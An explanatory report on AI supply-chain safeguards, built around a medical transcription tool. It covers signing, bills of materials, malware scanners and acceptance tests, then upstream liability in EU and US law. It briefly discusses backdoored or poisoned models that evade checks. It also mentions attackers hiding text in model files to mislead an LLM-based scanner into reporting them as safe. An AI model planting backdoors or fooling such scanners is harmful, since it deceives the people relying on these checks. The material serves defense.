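A developer who can't change a model can still change its inputs and outputs. This works with any hosted model, needs no help from the provider, and lets the developer keep using the same model. The transcription company could cut long silences from recordings, since Whisper tends to add words nobody said there, or hold back any summary that names a medicine missing from the transcript. It could also send the model a list of current doses with each request. *Knowledge Updating?* recommends supplying corrections this way instead of editing the weights.

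A filter can only act on errors it detects, and it can't restore a word that the speech service never transcribed. It also stops some good output. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 summaries contain an invented medicine, and a filter catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the other 990. It would flag about 58 summaries, of which 9 would be faulty. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 had the same drawback.

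Filters and corrections can also cause problems when the component underneath them improves. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, describes "correction cascades", in which developers build one model to correct another's output. The correction depends on the first model's particular mistakes, so improving that model can make the whole product worse.

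Suppose the speech service omits the decimal point from one medicine's dose, transcribing 2.5 mg as "25 mg". The company adds a step that divides this medicine's dose by ten. Months later, the provider fixes the fault. The transcript then gives 2.5 mg, and the company's step changes it to 0.25 mg. Unless the company tests the service for changes, it won't know when to remove the correction.

Sculley and colleagues also warn of undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without its developer's knowledge. A hospital might have written a billing program that searches the tool's summaries for the phrase "follow-up in two weeks". If a new model writes "return in a fortnight", the program will miss it, even though the summaries are just as good. The company could not have tested for this, because it did not know the program existed.

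### Why repairs do not reach derived models

The publisher of an open-weight model is in much the same position as that company, because it may not know who has built on its work. If it discovers a backdoor and releases clean weights, the transcription company's fine-tuned model doesn't change, because it is a separate file made from the old weights. The transcription company has to learn of the repair, download the new base model, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. If it started from another developer's medical version of the base model, it must first wait for that developer to do the same.

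The shortcut of saving the changes that fine-tuning made and adding them to the repaired weights may not work, because the effects of two changes don't simply add up. The earlier model multiplies a positive input by *a* × *b*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. A repair that raises *a* to 3 increases the multiplier from 6 to 9, and fine-tuning that raises *b* to 4 increases it from 6 to 8. Together, the two changes increase it to 12, which is a gain of 6, although the separate gains sum to 5. In a large model, a developer would have to test whether such a discrepancy mattered.

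Even simple repairs spread slowly. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors requires no retraining, yet most of the 24 derived models that Nguyen and colleagues examined had not been converted. Scanners had also flagged 43 of the 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones. The number with an inherited weakness may be higher, since nobody had scanned most of the 24 examined models. The study shows how long a fault can remain in derived models, but because it did not follow a repair from parent to child, it does not show how many developers would act on a warning.

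A derived model may also lose a repair it did receive. Hopkins and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning undid unlearning or fairness constraints that an upstream developer had applied. If the transcription company rebuilt its summariser on a repaired base model, it would still have to test the finished version for the original fault.

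## Which checks catch which faults?

After the transcription company rebuilds its summariser on repaired weights, it needs to know that it downloaded the right file and that the new version summarises visits well. A check for one may not help with the other. For example, comparing hashes can prove that two files are identical, but an exact copy of a faulty file has the same hash as the original, so a match doesn't show that the summariser works well.

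### Hashes and pinned versions

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since somebody calculated the hash. The developer has to get the expected hash from somewhere an attacker does not control. If a model's file and hash are on the same page, anyone who takes over that page can replace both.

Version pinning works best with a hash, because the installer can then reject a file whose contents have changed under the same version number. Neither is evidence that the version was good when the developer chose it.

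### Signing a model with Sigstore

A digital signature ties a file's hash to its publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Publishers then have to keep their private keys safe for years, and users have to find out which public key belongs to which publisher. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding both difficulties with Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software.

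1. The publisher logs in to an account with a company such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the publisher's identity.
2. The publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys and uses the private one to sign the account name, which proves that it holds that key.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate typically expires after ten minutes.
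4. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, combines the results into one hash, and signs it with the private key.
5. The program sends the hash, signature and certificate to a public log. Anyone can inspect the log, but nobody can remove or change an entry without leaving evidence. The log returns a proof that it contains the new entry.
6. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof alongside the model, and no longer needs the private key.

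The transcription company can then download the model, recalculate the hash, and check it against the signature, certificate and proof. It also needs to know which account should have signed the model, because an impostor can get a valid signature using their own account.

The log lets a publisher notice a signature they did not make, though it does not prevent a thief from signing a malicious model with the publisher's stolen account. It also makes it harder to give one customer a different version from everyone else's.

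Signing most models takes little time. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues signed the 30-gigabyte Llama-3.1-8B in about 1.5 seconds. The largest model they tried, at about 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, almost all of it spent on hashing. Hugging Face's older signing system, which required publishers to manage their own keys, covered fewer than 2% of the site's models.

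According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), Nvidia now signs the models in its own catalogue using a format based on Sigstore's. But the signatures give no protection unless developers set up their servers to check them when downloading a model.

### What a signature leaves out

A valid signature identifies the publisher and shows that nobody has altered the files since they were signed, but it is not evidence that the model behaves well. A publisher who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still sign the backdoored model. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 also had a genuine signature.

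A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through prompt templates and similar files, which publishers often leave unsigned. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the developer checks all of it when running the model.

Compressing a model by storing its weights at lower precision changes the files, so the original signature no longer matches. The title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) refers to this problem. If the transcription company downloads a compressed copy from a third party, it cannot use the original publisher's signature to check whether the third party only compressed the model or also changed its behaviour.

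### Attesting to training data

An attestation is a signed statement about a file. *Sentry* (2025) describes a format in which the statement lists the files it covers and their hashes. A training attestation might name the datasets, software and settings that produced a model.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose a way for a developer to commit to its training data without publishing it. The developer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and publishes that hash. Suppose there are four records, A, B, C and D. To prove that C is among them, the developer supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone can recalculate the final hash from these and compare it with the published one. For 100 million records, a proof needs only about 27 hashes, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million.

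In the full proposal, a secret key and a record's contents determine the record's position, so the developer can also prove that a record is absent by showing that its position is empty. Random numbers added before hashing keep the proofs from revealing other records. Committing to 100 million records took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds.

A patient could use such a proof to check whether a particular note was in the data. But the proof applies to the exact record, so a copy with one extra space would count as a different note. It also doesn't show that the developer trained on the data it committed to, so a dishonest developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another.

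Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest closing this gap by letting a trusted party inspect the training, using hardware that certifies what it has run, or using cryptographic proofs of the training itself. The cryptographic proofs that keep the data private do not yet work at the scale of large models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that developers lack an efficient way to carry attestations about training data over to derived models. Even a perfect attestation would show only which data the developer used, so if 250 of the documents were poisoned, it would include them without identifying them as poisoned.

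### A bill of materials for the transcription tool

A bill of materials helps a developer find a component once somebody has reported a fault in it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* in July 2026 with partners from more than a dozen other countries. It names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats. Under this guidance, the bill should give each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, hash, licence and relationships to other components, and should include transitive dependencies at every depth. Where information is missing, its author should state whether it is unknown or withheld.

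CISA's guidance applies to AI but adds no AI-specific fields. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a separate, voluntary list for AI in May, with sections on the record itself, the whole system, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The table below applies this list to the transcription tool.

| Component | What the company could record | What would probably be unknown |
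|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text service | Provider, dated model name, and what data the tool sends | The model's hash, its training data, and the software that runs it |
| Base language model | Publisher, exact version, hash, licence and declared parent model | Some or all of the training data |
| Fine-tuned summariser | Hash, training settings, and its links to the base model and hospital data | Very little |
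| Hospital data | Hash, source, preparation, terms of use, and a note that it contains medical records | Who originally transcribed some of the notes |
| Framework, serving library and their dependencies | Names, versions, hashes, licences, and which package requires which | Usually very little |
| Rented machines | Operating system, drivers and type of graphics chip | The provider's own software |

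Both formats can represent most of this. CycloneDX lists models as components and has separate entries for services. SPDX 3.0.1 requires each dataset entry to have both a declared licence, which the publisher states, and a concluded licence, which the record's author has worked out. A company that fills in both has to look into any disagreement. In January, SPDX (2026) released a test version of its next format, 3.1, which adds sections for services and hardware.

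With such a record, the company could have found LiteLLM 1.82.7 in March 2026 even if another package had installed it. The record has to be up to date, though. CISA recommends a new one for every release, but acknowledges that hosted services may change so often that this would overwhelm suppliers and customers. The G7 group warns that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and has to feed into tools that look for known vulnerabilities. Such tools work less well for models because few people publish lists of faults in particular weights.

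### How complete the records are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate CycloneDX records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool scored each record out of 100, and the average score was 54.31 and the highest 68.7.

The average score overstates how useful the records are. Every record got the full 20 points for required fields, but these only identify the record itself, for example by its format and serial number. The fields that matter for tracing faults were often empty. Only 39.35% of the records named a dataset, 16.74% described technical limitations, and 9.76% had a safety assessment. Nearly all had some text in the description field, but only 211 (0.22%) had a meaningful description.

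Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in every record, though at least one of these models' pages probably stated an intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected the results. The dataset figure is more believable because the field was often filled in, but a record that names one dataset may leave out others.

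### Malware scanners

A malware scan looks for harmful instructions in a file before or while a program loads it. *DITTO* (2026) tested four scanners, including its own, on 1,051 pickle-based models, of which 92 were malicious.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
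| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only files the scanner could scan, so ModelScan's 8.4% leaves out malicious files it could not scan. Fickling missed few malicious files because it flagged almost every file.

Scanners produce false alarms because harmless and malicious files can call the same functions. The object-detection model YOLO11, for instance, uses the function `getattr` to rebuild part of its network, and an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous. DITTO follows the file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then gives a language model a summary of how the file uses each suspicious function. DITTO takes about 4 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the other scanners.

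DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, but with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. An attacker might also hide text in the file to make the language model report that everything is normal. One such attempt failed in a preliminary test, which is weak evidence that better attempts would fail too.

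False alarms matter more in practice than in these tests, where about one file in eleven was malicious. If a company scanned 10,000 files and 10 were malicious, PickleScan would, at the rates above, flag all 10 along with about 2,870 harmless files. People would soon start ignoring its warnings. DITTO would flag all 10 and about 70 harmless files.

Results on an earlier set of 336 files, 84 of them labelled malicious, also varied widely. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that ModelScan missed 9 malicious files and a scanner called ModelTracer missed 40. PickleBall itself restricts what a file can do while loading, and it stopped every malicious file. But according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), it also rejected 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

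That paper's tool, ModelShield, monitors what a file does when it runs. It raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the 84 files. Some of the 37 it missed did nothing harmful when run, and one was a mislabeled harmless file, so the tool's real miss rate is lower than 37 in 84. No scanner of this kind examines what a model has learned, so a backdoored model in a safetensors file will pass, because the file contains no executable instructions.

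### Acceptance tests

In an acceptance test, developers run a new component on their own data before using it and compare the results with limits they set in advance. The test measures how well the component handles cases like those in the test, wherever the component came from.

A test needs more cases to find rarer errors. If a serious error affects a share *p* of visits, the chance that *n* randomly chosen visits contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a company that finds no serious errors in 300 visits can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. The same test would have a 74% chance of missing an error that affects one visit in 1,000. By the same reasoning, DITTO's perfect record on 92 malicious files is compatible with missing about 3% of similar ones.

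The company is more likely to catch faults if its tests include difficult cases, such as long silences, strong accents, one-word answers and medicines with similar names. It should run the finished product on the machines the product will use, because a test of the model alone would miss faults in the serving library. It can also check some things exactly, such as whether the tokeniser produces the expected numbers.

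An acceptance test will almost certainly miss a backdoor, because the testers don't know which trigger to include. It is also a poor test for a malicious package, which can steal passwords without affecting the summaries.

### Monitoring and fallbacks

Monitoring can detect faults that an acceptance test missed or that began afterwards. The transcription company could send the same few recordings to its speech service every day and apply the statistical tests for change described earlier. It could also count empty transcripts, watch for unexpected network connections, and record how often doctors correct a medicine's name.

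Monitoring detects a fault only after it has started to affect the product. Suppose an update spoils 2% of summaries, and doctors notice and report half of these. The first report will come after 100 visits on average, and by then about one other faulty summary will have gone unreported. A fall in corrections could mean that the tool has improved or that doctors have stopped reading carefully. Having a second clinician check a random sample would help the company tell which.

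A fallback is another way to do the work when a component fails, such as an older version of a model, a second supplier, or a doctor writing notes by hand. Unless the company has tried a fallback recently, it doesn't know whether the fallback works. A second speech service may have an expired access key, an outdated price plan, or a transcript format that the summariser cannot read. Switching some real work to that service every month would reveal these problems before an outage does.

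### The safeguards compared

In the table, "misses" means a component can pass the check and still have the fault, and "cannot" means the check does not deal with that kind of fault at all.

| Safeguard | Poisoned data | Backdoor | Silent bug | Malicious package | Hosted change | Outage | What "partly" covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Partly | Partly | Misses | Partly | Cannot | Cannot | Files altered after somebody calculated the hash |
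| Version pinning | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Cannot | Faults in later versions; for hosted models, mainly changes to the weights |
| Digital signature | Partly | Partly | Misses | Partly | Cannot | Cannot | Altered files and impostors |
| Training attestation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Cannot | Cannot | Training data and software already known to be faulty |
| Bill of materials | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Misses | Partly | Faults somebody has reported; suppliers that several components share |
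| Malware scan | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Partly | Cannot | Cannot | Harmful code that the scanner recognises |
| Acceptance test | Partly | Misses | Partly | Misses | Partly | Cannot | Errors common enough to appear in the test; for hosted changes, only if repeated |
| Monitoring | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Catches | Effects that somebody measures, after they begin |
| Tested fallback | Partly | Partly | Partly | Cannot | Partly | Partly | Further harm, once somebody has noticed the fault |

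These checks are weakest against backdoors. Hashes, pins and signatures help only if the original model had no backdoor, and monitoring helps only after somebody has used the trigger. A developer with the weights can also run specialised backdoor detectors, but these work for only some kinds of backdoor.

### Costs and conflicts

Pinning blocks useful updates as well as harmful ones. A middle option is to wait a week before installing any new release. This would have avoided both LiteLLM compromises, since the malicious versions were available for only a few hours, but it also delays every security fix by a week. Waiting works partly because other people install new versions immediately and discover the problems, so it would offer less protection if everyone did it.

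Acceptance tests make the delay longer. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check a summary against its recording, checking 300 visits takes 50 hours. A company that can't spend that long on every update will either test fewer visits or update less often.

A second speech supplier is most useful during outages. Suppose each service is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once only 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. But if they share a cloud region that is down 0.1% of the time, the company loses both services for at least about nine hours a year. A second supplier is less useful for catching transcription errors, because it may make many of the same ones. The company also has to test two services and send patients' recordings to another organisation.

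Safeguards can also introduce faults. Attackers reached LiteLLM's developers through the Trivy scanner, for example. A scanner with access to publishing credentials is another component in the chain, and it needs a pinned version and restricted permissions like any other.

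## Who is responsible for a fault that began upstream?

Even if the transcription company uses every safeguard it can afford, some upstream faults will reach patients. Suppose the speech service adds a medicine nobody mentioned to the transcript, the summary repeats it, and the doctor signs the summary. A second doctor reads the record, withholds a treatment that would interact with that medicine, and the patient gets worse. The patient could blame either doctor, the clinic, the transcription company or the speech provider. Each controlled part of what happened and can argue that another was responsible.

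### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this "many hands" problem to computer systems in 1996. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that hosted services have made the problem harder. A software vendor used to build other people's components into a product it then controlled. Now each supplier keeps running its own part after the sale, and usually nobody controls the whole chain.

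Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which a company cannot see who else is in its chain the accountability horizon. The speech provider may not know which of its customers transcribe medical visits rather than podcasts, and the transcription company doesn't know how the provider trained and tested the model. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so perhaps nobody in the chain can do one.

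The two companies also depend on each other unequally. A provider with thousands of customers would lose little if one left, while the transcription company might have no product without the provider. This lets the provider set the terms. Cobbe and colleagues rely on legal and technical analysis, which explains how responsibility can get lost but not how often it does.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of who has a stake in these chains, describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment. It adds that companies near the end of a chain can lose their reputation over problems that started elsewhere.

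### What developers think is their job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems about the harm their work might cause. The participants worked for companies and universities or contributed to open-source projects, in North America, Europe, Asia and Africa. They mostly agreed that harm was possible but thought preventing it was someone else's job.

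One engineer built a machine translation demonstration from existing open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, because others had made it, or for biased translations, because he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A participant further upstream compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines that a customer then uses to make gun barrels.

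Developers near the end of the chain passed responsibility on too. A technical lead at a virtual reality company was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers instead of him. He also worried about relying on Facebook's hardware and platform, which he compared to building on sand. A student writing software to detect cancer did not know how the X-ray machines that produced his data worked, so he could not judge the data's limitations.

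Widder and Nafus blame this partly on modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can work on without understanding the rest. Modularity is normally good engineering, but it also leads developers to treat everything outside their own part as somebody else's concern. Some participants did take responsibility. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn its face detector into a system for identifying people, although a determined customer could still have built one.

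The researchers found participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid recruitment and referrals from earlier participants, so the sample doesn't represent the industry. Only one of the 27 was a woman. The interviews predate the boom in products built on hosted language models, and they dealt with ethical harms more than technical faults. The interviews are good evidence that this way of thinking exists in several kinds of organisation, but they can't show how common it is or whether it leads to more accidents.

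### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. In the running example, the transcription company is the provider of the tool and the clinic is the deployer. The heaviest duties apply to providers of high-risk systems, which include some medical devices and systems for hiring.

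Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies that provider with a model, tool, service or other component (Schnurr, 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*). The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act does not list what this includes, though the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

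Suppliers who release a component to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The maintainers of a free audio library would therefore owe the transcription company nothing under this rule. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89*, the Act only encourages them to publish documentation such as model cards.

The requirement fits some supply chains badly. Schnurr points out that a company that rents a model through a cloud service may have a contract with the cloud firm but none with the model's maker. An AI agent may also look something up on a website whose owner doesn't know that a high-risk system is using it. The website is free to use but not open source, so the exemption doesn't clearly cover it. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes Schnurr's paper, and all three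 have a stake in how far these duties extend.

A company can also become a provider without having built the original system. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a clinic used a general chatbot to decide which patients to treat first, the clinic could take on a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker would then have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. That exception gives makers a reason to prohibit such uses in their terms, even if they expect customers to ignore them.

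Separate rules apply to makers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. Article 53 requires them to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. The information must cover the model's accepted uses, its inputs and outputs, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. This should fill some of the documentation gaps described earlier. Makers of genuinely open-source models don't have to supply this information unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

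These rules would help the transcription company with its language model but probably not with its speech service, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines use a model that only transcribes speech as an example of one that isn't general-purpose. The guidelines also suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Fine-tuning on two hospitals' data would use far less.

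### What the 2026 amendments delayed

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through a regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It gives late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons for more time.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models inform companies that build on them (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
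| High-risk rules, including Article 25, for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Makers of general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, an online guide to the Act, notes that the amendments did not withdraw any duty already in force. But the transcription company cannot yet use Article 25 to demand information from its speech provider.

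It may never be able to, because the tool may not be high-risk. AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it acts as a safety component, but the amendments narrowed that term to exclude AI meant only to assist users, save time or automate work. A company would probably describe a note-taking tool that way. The tool could still be high-risk if it counts as a medical device in its own right and needs outside approval. Whether it does depends largely on what the company says the tool is for, so a tool that only drafts notes may escape duties that apply to one that recommends treatment, even if both can put the wrong medicine in the record.

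### The revised Product Liability Directive

A regulator can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, but the fine doesn't compensate the patient. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation themselves. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under rules from 1985. Claimants have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that anybody was careless. Harm includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, and damage to private property or data.

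The directive settles an old argument by treating software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects introduced after the sale by updates they control.

If a faulty component makes the product defective, the patient can claim against both the product's manufacturer and the component's. Each is liable for the full amount, and whoever pays can then try to recover a share from the other. A component maker can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions.

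The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the resulting defects and has nobody upstream to share the cost. Courts may have to decide whether a large company's free release of a model's weights is a commercial activity, since the release may bring in business in other ways.

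Patients could rarely prove a software defect without the companies' records. A court can therefore order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

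### What the contracts promise

Companies in a chain also divide losses by contract. Cobbe and colleagues found that providers typically use standard contracts to disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use their services, and to reserve the right to change or withdraw those services.

| | OpenAI and Anthropic, standard business terms in 2025 | Hugging Face, for models that others upload |
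|---|---|---|
| Quality | Services come largely "as is", with no promise that outputs are accurate | The site comes "as is", and the uploader's licence usually disclaims any warranty too |
| Changes | The provider can update or retire models | The uploader can replace or delete files, but a downloaded copy stays the same |
| Limit on most claims | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | Very little for someone who downloads a free model |

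In its terms, OpenAI also promised that its services would broadly match their documentation. That promise is little help to a customer whose transcript contains a false medicine name if the documentation already warns of transcription errors. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a small transcription company probably can't.

If the company's speech provider uses the same limit and charges €3,000 a month, the company can normally recover no more than €36,000 from it, even if the company has to pay a patient €300,000 for a fault that was entirely the provider's. The patient is not bound by that contract and can claim the full amount directly from the provider under the directive.

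### The American position on components

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many state courts consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of legal principles by the American Law Institute. Under its section on components, a supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. A supplier of a sound component is liable only if the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective.

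Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over a chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide, including a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The ruling did not decide whether either company was liable, but it suggests that a model supplier can't assume an American court will look only at the company whose name is on the app.

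### The false medicine name

Suppose the patient in the example lives in the EU and the tool came onto the market after the directive took effect.

| Party | Likely claim against it | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and clinic | Negligence, under national law | The false entry looked plausible, and nothing marked it as doubtful |
| Transcription company | Defective product | It told doctors to check every summary |
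| Speech provider | Defective component | It advised against medical use, and the company designed the tool badly |
| Maintainers of a free audio library | Usually none | They did not supply the library commercially |

The transcription company is in the weakest position because it chose a speech service for medical use when the risk of invented text was public knowledge. Its instruction to check summaries would protect it less if the design made checking difficult, for example by deleting the recording. A doctor's carelessness would not reduce what the company owes the patient, although the company might recover part of the money from the clinic.

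The speech provider's warning is a serious but incomplete defence. A court could decide that the provider should have foreseen medical use anyway, especially if it sold or advertised to medical companies. If the provider had built a service for clinics, the warning would hardly help it.

The case could depend on whether the evidence was kept. Whisper's invented text tends to change from one run to the next, so transcribing the same recording months later might produce a perfect transcript. The company would need to have kept the original transcript, the recording and the model's name. Only the provider would know which weights and software it had used for the request. If neither company kept its records, the patient might have to rely on the court's power to presume a defect.

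### Where the duties should fall

The strongest argument for placing duties on suppliers is that they can fix a fault for every customer. Suppose a speech provider could spend €1 million to halve the number of invented medicine names. If 200 customers each lose €20,000 a year to these errors, the repair would save them €2 million in the first year. But each customer would save only €10,000, so none would pay for the repair alone, and a provider whose contracts exclude these losses has less reason to fund it. Customers also can't inspect the model or make the repair themselves. Legal scholars had already argued for strict liability for algorithmic systems because of the many-hands problem, according to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews.

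Suppliers reply that they can't foresee every use. The same speech model may caption films and transcribe surgical operations, and a duty to make it safe for surgery would raise the price of captions. Schnurr warns that suppliers facing uncertain or excessive duties may refuse to serve high-risk markets, including medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. This is a good argument against unlimited duties, but a weaker one against a duty to tell customers about known faults or upcoming changes. Cobbe and colleagues also suggest that providers could ask customers about their purposes, as banks do.

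Some people would place duties on the company that sells the finished product because it chose what the product would be used for. It can require doctors to confirm each medicine, which the speech provider cannot do, and it hears from clinics when something goes wrong. Patients also benefit from having one obvious company to claim against. If that company bears the loss, it has a reason to choose its suppliers carefully.

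Cobbe and colleagues replied to a version of this argument in criticising the draft AI Act. They argued that a downstream company held responsible for a model's training, which it can neither see nor change, may simply claim to comply. The final Act partly meets this criticism by requiring suppliers to share information, but only in the cases described above. A small company may also go bankrupt before it can compensate anyone.

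*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on regulated businesses that use AI, proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while still holding the business that uses the AI responsible. For the false medicine name, the provider would be responsible for disclosing that its model invents text and for announcing updates. The transcription company would be responsible for testing the service on medical speech and designing a proper review, and the clinic for giving doctors time to carry it out. The directive works well alongside this division because it lets the patient claim in full from either company without working out their shares. The weak point is the contract between the two companies, which can leave the smaller one paying for a fault that only the larger one could have repaired.
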